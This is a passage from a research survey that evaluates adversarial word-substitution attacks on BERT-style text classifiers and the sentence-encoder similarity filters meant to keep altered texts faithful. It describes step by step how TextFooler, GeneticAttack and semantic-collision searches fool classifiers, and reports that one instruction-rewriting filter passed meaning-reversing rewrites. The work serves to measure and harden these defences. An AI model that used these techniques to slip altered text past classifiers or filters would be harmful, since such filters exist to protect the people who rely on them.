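The "systems" columns show how well a measure's scores match human judgments of which of two translation systems is better. For passages, the 2025 figure is how often a measure ranks two translations of the same text the same way people do, and the 2026 figure is a correlation. Figures can be compared only within a column.

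In both 2025 and 2026, chrF roughly matched COMET22 on passages and beat it on ranking systems. Language models ranked systems better in 2025, and by 2026 the best of them clearly led on both tasks.

chrF's rank on passages in 2025 looks more impressive than its score. Lavie and colleagues included a control measure that uses only the translation, without the source or a reference, and so has no information about what the text was supposed to mean. The control scored 0.494. chrF scored six points higher, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower, though chrF had a reference translation and GPT-4.1 did not. Lavie and colleagues call the success of the older measures surprising and do not settle on an explanation. They note that the texts were harder and longer than in earlier years and covered more languages.

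chrF's dependence on a reference is a weakness when the reference is poor. In 2025 its agreement with people about systems was 0.152 lower for the languages with poor references than for those with good ones, compared with a drop of 0.030 for GPT-4.1. The 2026 contest raises a different concern. According to WMT (2026), its references came from people correcting machine translations or from automatic generation, where earlier contests had used translations written from scratch. A corrected translation keeps much of the machine's wording, which could make overlap look like quality. *LocQE* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In its data from software and product translation, where people had edited machine output, overlap measures agreed with human judgments much better than in earlier work, and the later edits tended to stay close to the original version.

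Attacks often produce complete failures, such as "de plus", and chrF detects these inconsistently. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each measure identified translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. For Egyptian Arabic, chrF scored 80% and Claude 4 scored 77%. For Serbian, where some systems had written in the wrong script, chrF scored 17%, Claude 4 scored 73% and a second human annotator scored 86%.

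Few developers now optimize for chrF, which partly explains its advantage over trained measures. Some translation systems in the 2025 contest had been tuned to score well on automatic measures, which makes those measures less reliable for rating their output. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned, COMET22's agreement with human ratings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. An attack that keeps only the alterations with a high chrF also optimizes for chrF, so chrF may be less reliable there than it was in these contests.

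## TextFooler and the search for a safe similarity threshold

Attacks on text classifiers usually use a sentence encoder and a similarity threshold to check that an altered text keeps its meaning. The best-known example is TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to discard replacements that change the sentence too much. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Morris and colleagues then paid people to judge whether the altered texts kept their meaning, and looked for thresholds at which the judges would agree that they did. Most of the attacks failed under those thresholds.

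### How TextFooler picks its words

TextFooler needs only the classifier's scores for each label. It first ranks the words of a text by importance, deleting each word in turn and recording how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion also changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that "the film is terrible" is negative, but only 40% sure once "terrible" is deleted. The importance of "terrible" is then (0.95 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.05), or 1.10.

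The attack starts with the most important word and takes its 50 nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. In most such spaces "good" and "bad" lie close together, because they occur in the same contexts. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. It drops neighbours that are a different part of speech or whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold.

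It then tries each remaining neighbour in the sentence and keeps those with high enough USE similarity. If any of them changes the classifier's label, the attack chooses the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it makes the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

One successful attack reworded a review that called a film's characters "totally estranged from reality" and their situations "contrived". The new version called the characters "fully estranged" and placed them in "engineered circumstances", and the classifier changed its label from negative to positive. Most readers would call the new label a real error. Jin and colleagues also list failures, such as changing "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" has several senses, and the attack chose a synonym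 for the wrong one.

TextFooler does not replace common function words. In TextAttack's version, the list of protected words includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot make the simplest negation errors. The list doesn't include "hardly", and in one example that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

### The thresholds in the paper and in the code

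Jin and colleagues give the word threshold as 0.7 but never state the sentence threshold. TextAttack's developers worked from the released code and noted in their comments that it set the word threshold to 0.5. They also noted that it measured sentence similarity as one minus the angle between the embeddings in radians, without dividing the angle by π as the usual formula does. The code required a sentence similarity of at least 0.5, so it allowed any angle up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees), or a cosine similarity of at least 0.88. TextAttack expresses the same limit as an angular similarity of 0.84.

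This slip makes the published similarity scores hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues report a seemingly low average of 0.65 for BERT on short film reviews. If they calculated it with the same formula, the average angle was about 0.35 radians and the cosine about 0.94.

Two other settings make the filter weaker than its threshold suggests. The filter compares each candidate with the current text instead of the original, so the meaning can drift with each replacement. It also compares stretches of 15 words and skips any text shorter than that. In SNLI, a dataset of caption-based sentence pairs, the sentences that TextFooler alters average eight words. If the original code had the same rule, it did not check most of them.

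That would explain a result in Jin and colleagues' tests. Turning off the sentence filter lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on short film reviews, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The average similarity on SNLI also barely changed, which they attributed to USE being less sensitive in short sentences.

Jin and colleagues also compared USE similarity with the share of words changed, which accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity for classification and 97% for entailment. They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has been altered. It also suggests that the encoder added little to a simple count of changed words, which does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

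### Asking people whether two texts are similar

Jin and colleagues had two judges compare the meaning of 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI sentences with the originals, rating each one similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI sentences, which Jin and colleagues took to mean that the judges saw little difference between the altered texts and the originals.

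In *TextFool*, an earlier draft, Jin and colleagues reported scores lower by about a quarter of the scale, 0.67 for the film reviews and 0.59 for SNLI, using the same three answers. The automatic results for these two attacks, including the share of words changed, are identical in the draft and the published paper, so the attack itself probably changed little, and the reason for the higher published ratings is unclear. The published paper describes its judges as native English speakers who had passed a test batch, but the draft doesn't describe its judges.

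*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had presented GeneticAttack a year earlier, along with a similar survey. GeneticAttack creates 60 altered copies of a text, each with one word replaced. It then combines copies to produce a new generation, favouring those that have moved the classifier furthest towards the wrong label, and replaces another word in each. It repeats this up to 20 times. Replacements come from the eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space, and a language model selects the four that fit the context best. The attack does not use a sentence encoder. On IMDB film reviews, it succeeded 97% of the time against an LSTM and changed 14.7% of the words.

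Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate the similarity of 100 pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, and they concluded that "the perceived difference is also small". But the midpoint of that scale is 2.5, so the average was only slightly on the similar side. The sentiment result was stronger, with 92.3% of the volunteers' labels for the altered reviews matching the original label. This suggests that the attack mostly preserved the correct label, but it doesn't show whether the attack preserved the meaning.

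### Asking people whether the meaning is preserved

Morris and colleagues object to asking raters whether two sentences are "similar". People tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things, and an attack that swaps a few words always produces pairs that share most of their words. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Morris and colleagues hired their raters, offers a ready-made questionnaire that runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

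One of their examples is a line praising a film in which the actors and director "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the thirteen words in the full line are the same, so a rater could fairly call the two versions similar, but their meanings clearly differ. The classifier was therefore correct when it stopped labeling the review positive.

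Morris and colleagues instead showed raters the two texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and asked how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They sampled 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per example. They required an average of 4 ("agree") for meaning to count as preserved.

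TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The table converts these and the earlier ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Attack | Asked about similarity | Asked whether meaning is preserved |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, short film reviews | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GeneticAttack | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Both attacks did worse when the question was about meaning, as Morris and colleagues would predict. The size of the wording's effect is uncertain because the surveys also used different judges and examples, and the highlighting drew attention to every change. The *TextFool* draft reported 0.67 with a question about similarity, so the choice of judges may matter nearly as much as the wording. Morris and colleagues do not report asking comparable raters both questions about the same pairs, which would isolate the effect of the wording.

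Researchers continued to ask people how similar the original and altered texts were. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) had three volunteers score similarity from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.77 and 0.84 on two datasets, and the paper concluded that most of the changes were imperceptible to people. But the volunteers saw both texts, and their scores measure how alike the texts were, not whether anyone would notice a change.

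Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler outscored GeneticAttack because it relies on USE. The attacks also differ in how many words they change. Against LSTMs on IMDB, TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words and GeneticAttack changed nearly three times as many.

### How the stricter thresholds were found

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters, starting with the word-similarity filter. They showed raters pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally keep a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the two words and raised the threshold from the 0.5 in TextFooler's code to 0.9.

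With that filter in place, they ran the attack at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, measuring similarity with a BERT encoder instead of USE. The encoder had been trained further on entailment pairs and then on pairs with human similarity ratings. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold, and on average, raters agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which rejected any replacement that introduced an error, and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

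This procedure has an advantage over choosing a threshold from ordinary sentence pairs because the raters saw only texts that had passed the filters and fooled the classifier. Their scores therefore reflect the attack's tendency to select texts that the filters wrongly accept.

The table shows the results against BERT. The first three datasets are reviews, and the last two are collections of entailment pairs.

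| Dataset | Rating, TextFooler | Rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 14% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 15% |

The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. The ratings rose to about 4, although Yelp's stayed just below the required score. Nobody rated examples from the two entailment datasets before or after the change, so there is no direct evidence about whether those examples preserved meaning.

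The altered texts also became harder to spot. Raters saw one film review at a time and judged whether a computer had altered it. They were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler and 58.8% for TFAdjusted, where random guessing would give 50%.

Using the same thresholds for both attacks also changed how they compared. Jin and colleagues had reported a success rate of 95.8% for TextFooler on SNLI, against 70.0% for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the new filters on short film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 10.3% of the time and GeneticAttack 10.9%, with almost the same ratings. TextFooler needed 28 classifier queries per text, while GeneticAttack needed 4,160. Much of TextFooler's earlier lead in success rate may therefore have come from looser limits on its replacements.

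### What the stricter filters threw away

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks when only good synonyms are allowed. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) later reached a similar view in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. But stricter filters also reject more faithful alterations, and Morris and colleagues do not report how many theirs rejected.

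They print ten attempted attacks chosen at random from the short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them, and TFAdjusted on one. Several of the successes that TFAdjusted lost had changed the review's meaning. In one, "beautifully articulated portrayals" had become "terribly jointed portrayals", and the classifier had rightly changed its label to negative. Another case is less clear. TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the label went from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Many readers would accept that replacement, in which case the filter hid a real error.

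The one attack that survived changed "clever bits" to "clever traits" in a mixed film review. The reviewer praised the film's hook but called the film "only partly satisfying". BERT originally classified the review as negative with only 60.8% confidence, and after the change it classified it as positive with 56.9% confidence. This is technically an error, but a small one, because either label would have been reasonable for this review.

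To see which filter blocked the most attacks, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Filters in use | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.3% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Without the grammar checker | 11.5% | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Without the sentence filter | 27.3% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Without the word filter | 40.0% | 29.4% | 81.5% |

Removing the word filter raised the success rate most on all three datasets. On IMDB the rate returned almost to its original 85.0%, even though every altered review still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. The reviews average 215 words, so a few bad replacements probably moved the embedding very little. Even a sentence threshold this high may therefore barely restrict attacks on long texts.

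The ablation counts the attacks each filter blocked, but without ratings for each row, it cannot show which filter was better at telling good replacements from bad ones.

A strict limit on word similarity may not be enough either. For vectors of length 1, the distance d between two words satisfies d² = 2 − 2cos, so a cosine of 0.9 is a distance of 0.45. GeneticAttack's stated limit was a distance of 0.5, or a cosine of 0.875, which is nearly as strict as 0.9. Its examples still averaged only 2.70. Some attacks apply such limits to the squared distance, and if GeneticAttack's code did so, its limit was a looser cosine of 0.75. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that small shifts in meaning add up when an attack changes one word in seven.

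### How far the 0.98 can be trusted

The 0.98 threshold was set for one BERT encoder, used after a word-similarity filter of 0.9. Morris and colleagues call the 0.98 figure a USE threshold in the notes published with their code, but their paper describes the BERT encoder.

The threshold can't simply be reused with another encoder, as Cao's results already suggested. On one set of sentence pairs, *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) matched a cosine of 0.8 to a human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with InferSent, sentences with two people swapped had an average similarity of 0.98, so a threshold set at that level would reject the average synonym replacement, which scored lower.

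Encoders differ much less in how they rank pairs by similarity than in the similarity values they give. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) compared two encoders on 18,785 pairs of idioms and found a rank correlation of 0.784, but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs with each encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* therefore proposes converting each encoder's cosines to the scale of human ratings, after which one threshold selects pairs with nearly the same precision whatever the encoder. The conversion keeps each encoder's ranking, so if an encoder scores a bad replacement above a good one, as encoders often do with antonyms, the bad one will still score higher after conversion.

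The human ratings behind the threshold are also uncertain. The most popular of the five answers got an average of 5.09 votes out of ten for the original attacks and 5.6 for examples made at the 0.98 threshold. Ten people answering at random would produce about 3.8, so the raters agreed more than chance would predict, but typically about half of them chose a different answer. Morris and colleagues did not test their raters with easy pairs whose answers were known, and they say they would do so in future.

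An average of about 4 can also hide bad examples. If raters gave 76% of the altered texts a 5 and the rest a 1, the average would be 4.04, although nearly a quarter of the texts had lost their meaning completely. The real ratings were surely less extreme, but the published averages don't show how many texts were rated too low to count as preserving meaning. That share matters more than the average when counting how many of an attack's successes are valid.

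In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) write that Morris and colleagues found that 38% of automatic alterations changed the meaning despite high similarity scores. That figure is the share that introduced grammatical errors, which an earlier version of Morris and colleagues' paper gave as 45%. Alkaeed and colleagues also write that human judges found that 97% of TextFooler's examples kept their meaning, but Jin and colleagues reported average similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.86. They describe 0.84 as a cosine threshold for word vectors, but it is the angular threshold for sentences in TextAttack's copy. Their broader point, that similarity scores are a poor check on clinical text, doesn't depend on any of these figures.

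Researchers still rely on encoder similarity without a human check. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) measures meaning preservation by USE cosine similarity, and *destroR* (2025), which attacks classifiers of Bangla text, sets a minimum similarity score from another encoder, LaBSE. *destroR* acknowledges that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short texts and that people still need to confirm its successful attacks. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a similarity threshold only to narrow the search, before an entailment model decides which texts to accept.

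## Sentence encoders tested with antonyms and random words

A direct way to test a sentence encoder is to replace words in a text when the effect on meaning is already known. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, did this with AG-News, a dataset of news stories labeled with one of four topics. They took the positions where TextFooler had changed a word, inserted substitutes of their own choosing, and measured the USE similarity to the original text. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

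### Six kinds of substitute

Chiang and Lee took most of their substitutes from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of each English word and the synonyms for each sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" under a different sense.

| Substitute | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| Synonym for the right sense | usually keeps the meaning |
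| Synonym for another sense | usually changes it |
| Another form of the same word | mostly keeps it, but often breaks the grammar |
| Antonym | changes it |
| Random frequent word | changes it |
| Random rare word | changes it |

The texts averaged 39 words, of which TextFooler had changed about nine. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per text, always with the same kind of substitute. Like TextFooler, they compared a 15-word window around the latest replacement with the same stretch of the original.

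Similarity fell as more words were replaced, but antonyms scored close to both kinds of synonym throughout. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even random frequent words kept similarity roughly above 0.80, while attacks commonly set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. BERT-Attack and CLARE, which take their replacements from a language model's predictions, set it at 0.7 or lower, so a text full of random frequent words would typically pass. TextFooler's minimum of 0.88 would reject many of those texts, but it would not separate antonyms from synonyms.

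When Chiang and Lee compared whole texts, the similarities were even higher, so the short window does not explain the high scores. Two newer encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, gave much the same results as USE. Two others, trained further on the human ratings of the STS Benchmark, separated antonyms from synonyms better on average. However, one of these is marked as deprecated on Hugging Face because it produces low-quality embeddings, so doing well on antonyms does not make an encoder good in general.

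### Why a threshold cannot separate them

Some of the averages differed, but a filter has to accept or reject individual texts. Chiang and Lee plotted the individual similarities for one and for eight replacements, and the distributions for the six kinds overlapped heavily.

Suppose that synonym replacements have an average similarity of 0.95 and antonym replacements 0.94, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. These figures are invented, but they show what a threshold can achieve when two distributions overlap:

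| Threshold | Synonyms accepted | Antonyms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.94 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 removes most of the antonyms but also most of the synonyms. If the attack tries equal numbers of each, antonyms still make up 36% of what passes, down from 49%.

### What the word filter catches

TextFooler also filters individual substitutions by the cosine between the two words' counter-fitted vectors, which place antonyms far apart. Chiang and Lee used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well this cosine separates right-sense synonyms from each of the other kinds of substitute. At any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect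 filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 if the synonyms and the other substitutes are equally common.

| Right-sense synonyms against | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The word filter therefore catches nearly all the antonyms that USE misses. USE's weakness matters most for attacks without such a filter, including BERT-Attack and BAE, which both use BERT's predictions. Even so, of the 2,380 words that BAE replaced in its attacks on a BERT classifier, only eight were replaced with an antonym listed in WordNet. But 89% of the replacements were in none of the WordNet lists, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people how many of those changed the meaning.

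Synonyms for the wrong sense are a more common problem. PWWS, an attack that picks words from WordNet without checking their sense, replaced about 26,600 words in the AG-News texts. Chiang and Lee classified 75.4% of the replacements as synonyms for the wrong sense and 20.2% as synonyms for the right one. They used software to identify each word's sense, so the percentages are approximate. PWWS uses no similarity filter, but adding one would probably not help much, since USE scored both kinds of synonym equally and the word vectors separated them only slightly better than guessing.

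### Stricter thresholds and inflected forms

Morris and colleagues responded to bad replacements by raising both similarity thresholds and adding a grammar checker, LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee reply that this favours inflected forms. The 0.433 in the table is below chance because a word's inflected forms tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. A stricter threshold therefore removes "commend" as a substitute for "recommend" before it removes "recommends".

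The grammar checker should then reject the ungrammatical forms, but it often misses them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed their verbs to the wrong forms, as in "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors on average. In one of TFAdjusted's successful attacks, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

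This objection is stronger against the grammar of TFAdjusted's examples than against their meaning. A reader can tell what "world oil marketed" should say, and a classifier that assigns the story a different topic because of it has still made an error. Chiang and Lee accept that such changes expose a weakness in the classifier, but they count the examples as invalid because their definition also requires that an altered text add no grammatical errors.

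### Attacking the encoder directly

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls an altered text that a filter wrongly accepts a "second-order adversarial example". In one case, an entailment model had to decide whether "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". Changing the second sentence to "Two women are standing down" made the model switch from entailment to contradiction, which is correct. The USE similarity between the two versions was 0.93, so a typical attack would have counted the new answer as an error.

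To find such cases, Morris attacked the filter itself with a search that replaces at least three words with WordNet antonyms and succeeds if the similarity stays above the threshold. The search uses a language model, GPT-2, to exclude antonyms that are too unlikely in their context. For comparison, an ordinary attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms and succeeds if the text passes the same filter and changes the classifier's label. Morris counts these successes as first-order examples, meaning real errors by the classifier.

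Lowering the threshold lets both attacks succeed more often. Morris plots one success rate against the other as the threshold changes and calls the result the constraint robustness curve. With a good filter, the synonym attack succeeds often at thresholds where the antonym attack still fails. The score is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 70% and 30%, the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.5.

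The table gives the range of scores across three classifiers for each dataset, with 100 texts per attack:

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.678 to 0.730 | 0.569 to 0.590 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.423 to 0.511 | 0.290 to 0.407 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.383 to 0.466 | 0.382 to 0.448 |

USE did better than BERTScore for all nine classifiers, although by only 0.001 for one of them. Morris calls USE effective as a filter, but says neither measure scored especially high.

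At any threshold, the ordinary attack found more than twice as many examples as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most of the examples found by attacks on text may be real errors by the classifier. Chiang and Lee's finding that many WordNet synonyms have the wrong sense weakens this conclusion, because some of the examples Morris counted as first-order had probably changed the meaning too. The antonym attack also needed three words with a listed antonym that suited the context, so its lower success rate may partly reflect a shortage of antonyms.

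Replacing three words with antonyms doesn't always reverse a text's meaning, either. In one example, a film that "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" became one that "may displease those who hate" them. The two claims are compatible, and the clearest change was that "young science fiction fans" became "old" ones.

Morris also tested both measures without an attack, by replacing 10% to 50% of the words in 1,000 SNLI sentences with either synonyms or antonyms. USE had an AUC of 0.635, meaning that a random synonym version scored higher for similarity to its original than a random antonym version did 63.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. BERTScore did better, at 0.710, even though it did worse as a filter. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at detecting changes to one or two words, and USE at detecting larger changes.

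Tests of word order gave similar results. On PAWS, a collection in which many non-paraphrases contain nearly the same words in a different order, USE scored 0.608 and BERTScore 0.662. On ordinary question pairs from Quora, USE scored 0.827 and BERTScore 0.764.

### Unrelated texts with high similarity

Antonym swaps leave most of a sentence unchanged. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) instead looked for unrelated texts that a model scores as equivalent, which they call semantic collisions. These are the reverse of adversarial examples, in which similar inputs get different outputs.

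Song and colleagues' search starts with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary at each position of the new text. The proportions can change gradually, so the search can use the model's gradients to raise the similarity. It then picks an actual word for each position in turn, keeping several candidate texts, and repeats both steps until the score stops rising. To keep the new text unrelated to the input, they banned the input's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the input. A second version also favours text that has a high probability under a language model, which makes the collisions more fluent.

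| Task | Success means | Unrestricted | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases (Microsoft corpus) | judged a paraphrase | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Detecting paraphrases (Quora questions) | judged a paraphrase | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Choosing a chat reply | ranked first | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Summarizing by picking a sentence | ranked first | 99.4% | 30.4% |
| Searching for documents | irrelevant article reaches the top 10 | 49.9% | 12.3% |

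Some of the collisions are more related to their inputs than the name suggests. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer or its sellers are "hoaxing", one collision was "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince". The model was at least 99% confident that this was a paraphrase. That is clearly wrong, but "Seller" and "marijuana" do relate to the question.

These results do not mean that texts like this regularly pass the filters in word-substitution attacks. Most of the models that Song and colleagues attacked read the two texts together or rank whole documents, while a filter such as USE compares separate embeddings. The chat model in the table is the closest to such a filter. The search also needs full access to the model it attacks, and its collisions may not work on a different one. On the Microsoft corpus, 64.5% of the unrestricted collisions for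 one BERT model also worked on another that differed only in its random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa, a different pretrained model. Checking each text with a second, different encoder would have stopped these collisions, unless the attacker had optimized against both.

Filtering out unlikely text works against the unrestricted collisions but not the fluent ones. A filter based on GPT-2 that removed 90% of the fluent collisions on the Microsoft corpus would also discard 94.9% of the real sentences.

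### Why opposites get similar embeddings

The usual explanation for why models place antonyms close together is that opposites occur in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The words around "hot" and "cold" are identical, so a model that learns from those words has little information to separate the two.

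Recent embeddings, like InferSent's, contain differences in meaning that cosine similarity barely reflects. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared thousands of synonym and antonym pairs using several models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3 family. The cosine similarities of the two groups had much the same distribution. But a small neural network trained on embeddings from the larger OpenAI model told synonyms from antonyms with 84.6% accuracy, even for words that did not occur in its training pairs.

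Counter-fitting corrects this for single words, as the 0.980 shows, but it needs lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Sentence encoders have a further problem because, according to Chiang and Lee, most aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

### Recent embedding models

Newer models do better, though not reliably. Cao tested recent encoders on simple negations and on a harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg. In SemAntoNeg, an encoder has to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and antonyms, so guessing would score 33.3%. For example, it should place "the film is not bad" closer to "the film is good" than it places "the film is bad" or "the film is not good".

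The last column shows the results after Cao gave more weight to some of the numbers in each embedding. The method uses 200 training examples to find the numbers that most help bring the paraphrase closer than the other candidates.

| Encoder | Correct | Correct after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 32.1% | 45.2% |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 48.0% | 65.7% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 55.0% | 72.0% |
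| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 66.5% | 80.6% |
| multilingual-e5 | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 81.8% | 87.4% |

The first encoder, which Chiang and Lee had also tested, did no better than guessing. The best encoder, built on a language model with seven billion parameters, still got nearly one question in five wrong. SFR-Embedding-2_R, built on a model of the same size, got only 58.5% right, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. The reweighting also depends on the examples used to derive the weights. When Cao used simple negations instead, the average gain on SemAntoNeg was only 2.4 points.

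Encoders can separate negation from harmless changes very well in favourable conditions. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in a text and compared how similar the altered texts were to the originals. For short Dutch descriptions of skills, the two distributions of similarity from the GroNLP encoder overlapped by only 0.0221, where 1 means identical. A threshold at the point where they cross would misjudge only about 1% of the altered texts. But nearly all of these descriptions had fewer than ten words, so one added word could have a large effect. With the older fastText model, the texts with "not" were closer to the originals than those with an added article.

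There is less evidence on word order. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that LLaMA2 was the most sensitive to jumbled sentences of the models it compared. That is a useful sign, but jumbling usually produces nonsense, and an encoder that detects it may still miss the change in meaning when two people swap places in a sentence that stays fluent.

Many tests of negation also make encoders look worse than they are, because they compare a negation that changes one word with a paraphrase that changes many. Cao's polar bear headline is an example. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured overlap as the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full rewordings about 0.06. In 13 of 18 such tests, every reversal scored higher than every rewording.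 When Frias used reversals and paraphrases that both had an overlap of about 0.72, the two best encoders reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90.

This second comparison is closer to a word-substitution attack, where substituting a synonym or an antonym changes the same number of words. It suggests that the best current encoders are better filters than USE, which scored 0.635 in Morris's test, although the two tests used different texts. The evidence is weak because each comparison had only ten pairs of each type, and the 95% interval for the score of 0.90 is 0.73 to 1.

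A good ranking still needs a suitable threshold, and the best threshold differed by a median of 0.26 between closely and loosely worded pairs. A filter for word substitutions mostly compares closely worded pairs, so this difference matters less for inputs than for outputs, where a translation or summary may change completely.

Frias also tested a filter already in use that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The filter requires a cosine similarity of only 0.60, and it accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. No threshold would have separated the faithful rewrites from the harmful ones, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993 and the harmful ones between 0.832 and 0.9997. The scores distinguished negations from faithful rewrites about as well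 as chance. They did much worse on changed quantities and on instructions weakened from "must" to "should", which usually scored higher than the faithful rewrites.

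## Attack success recounted by human readers

Researchers can show an attack's successful examples to human readers and count only those the readers accept, instead of relying on a similarity filter. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) did this for TextFooler and its stricter version, TFAdjusted, in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%.

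### The recount

Herel and colleagues attacked RoBERTa classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. They ran each attack with three similarity measures: USE, BERTScore and their own Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE). Five people, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, then rated up to 100 successful examples from each combination. They rated how far they agreed that the original and altered texts had a similar meaning, ignoring typos and grammar, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A pair counted as having the same meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5.

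The recounted rate is the claimed rate multiplied by the share of rated examples that passed. The table gives the claimed rate first and the recounted rate second, in per cent. A dash marks combinations with too few successes to rate.

| Attack and measure | Offensive tweets | Hate speech tweets | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, USE | 75.4 / 20.4 | 69.1 / 27.0 | 96.4 / 41.5 | 90.5 / 7.2 |
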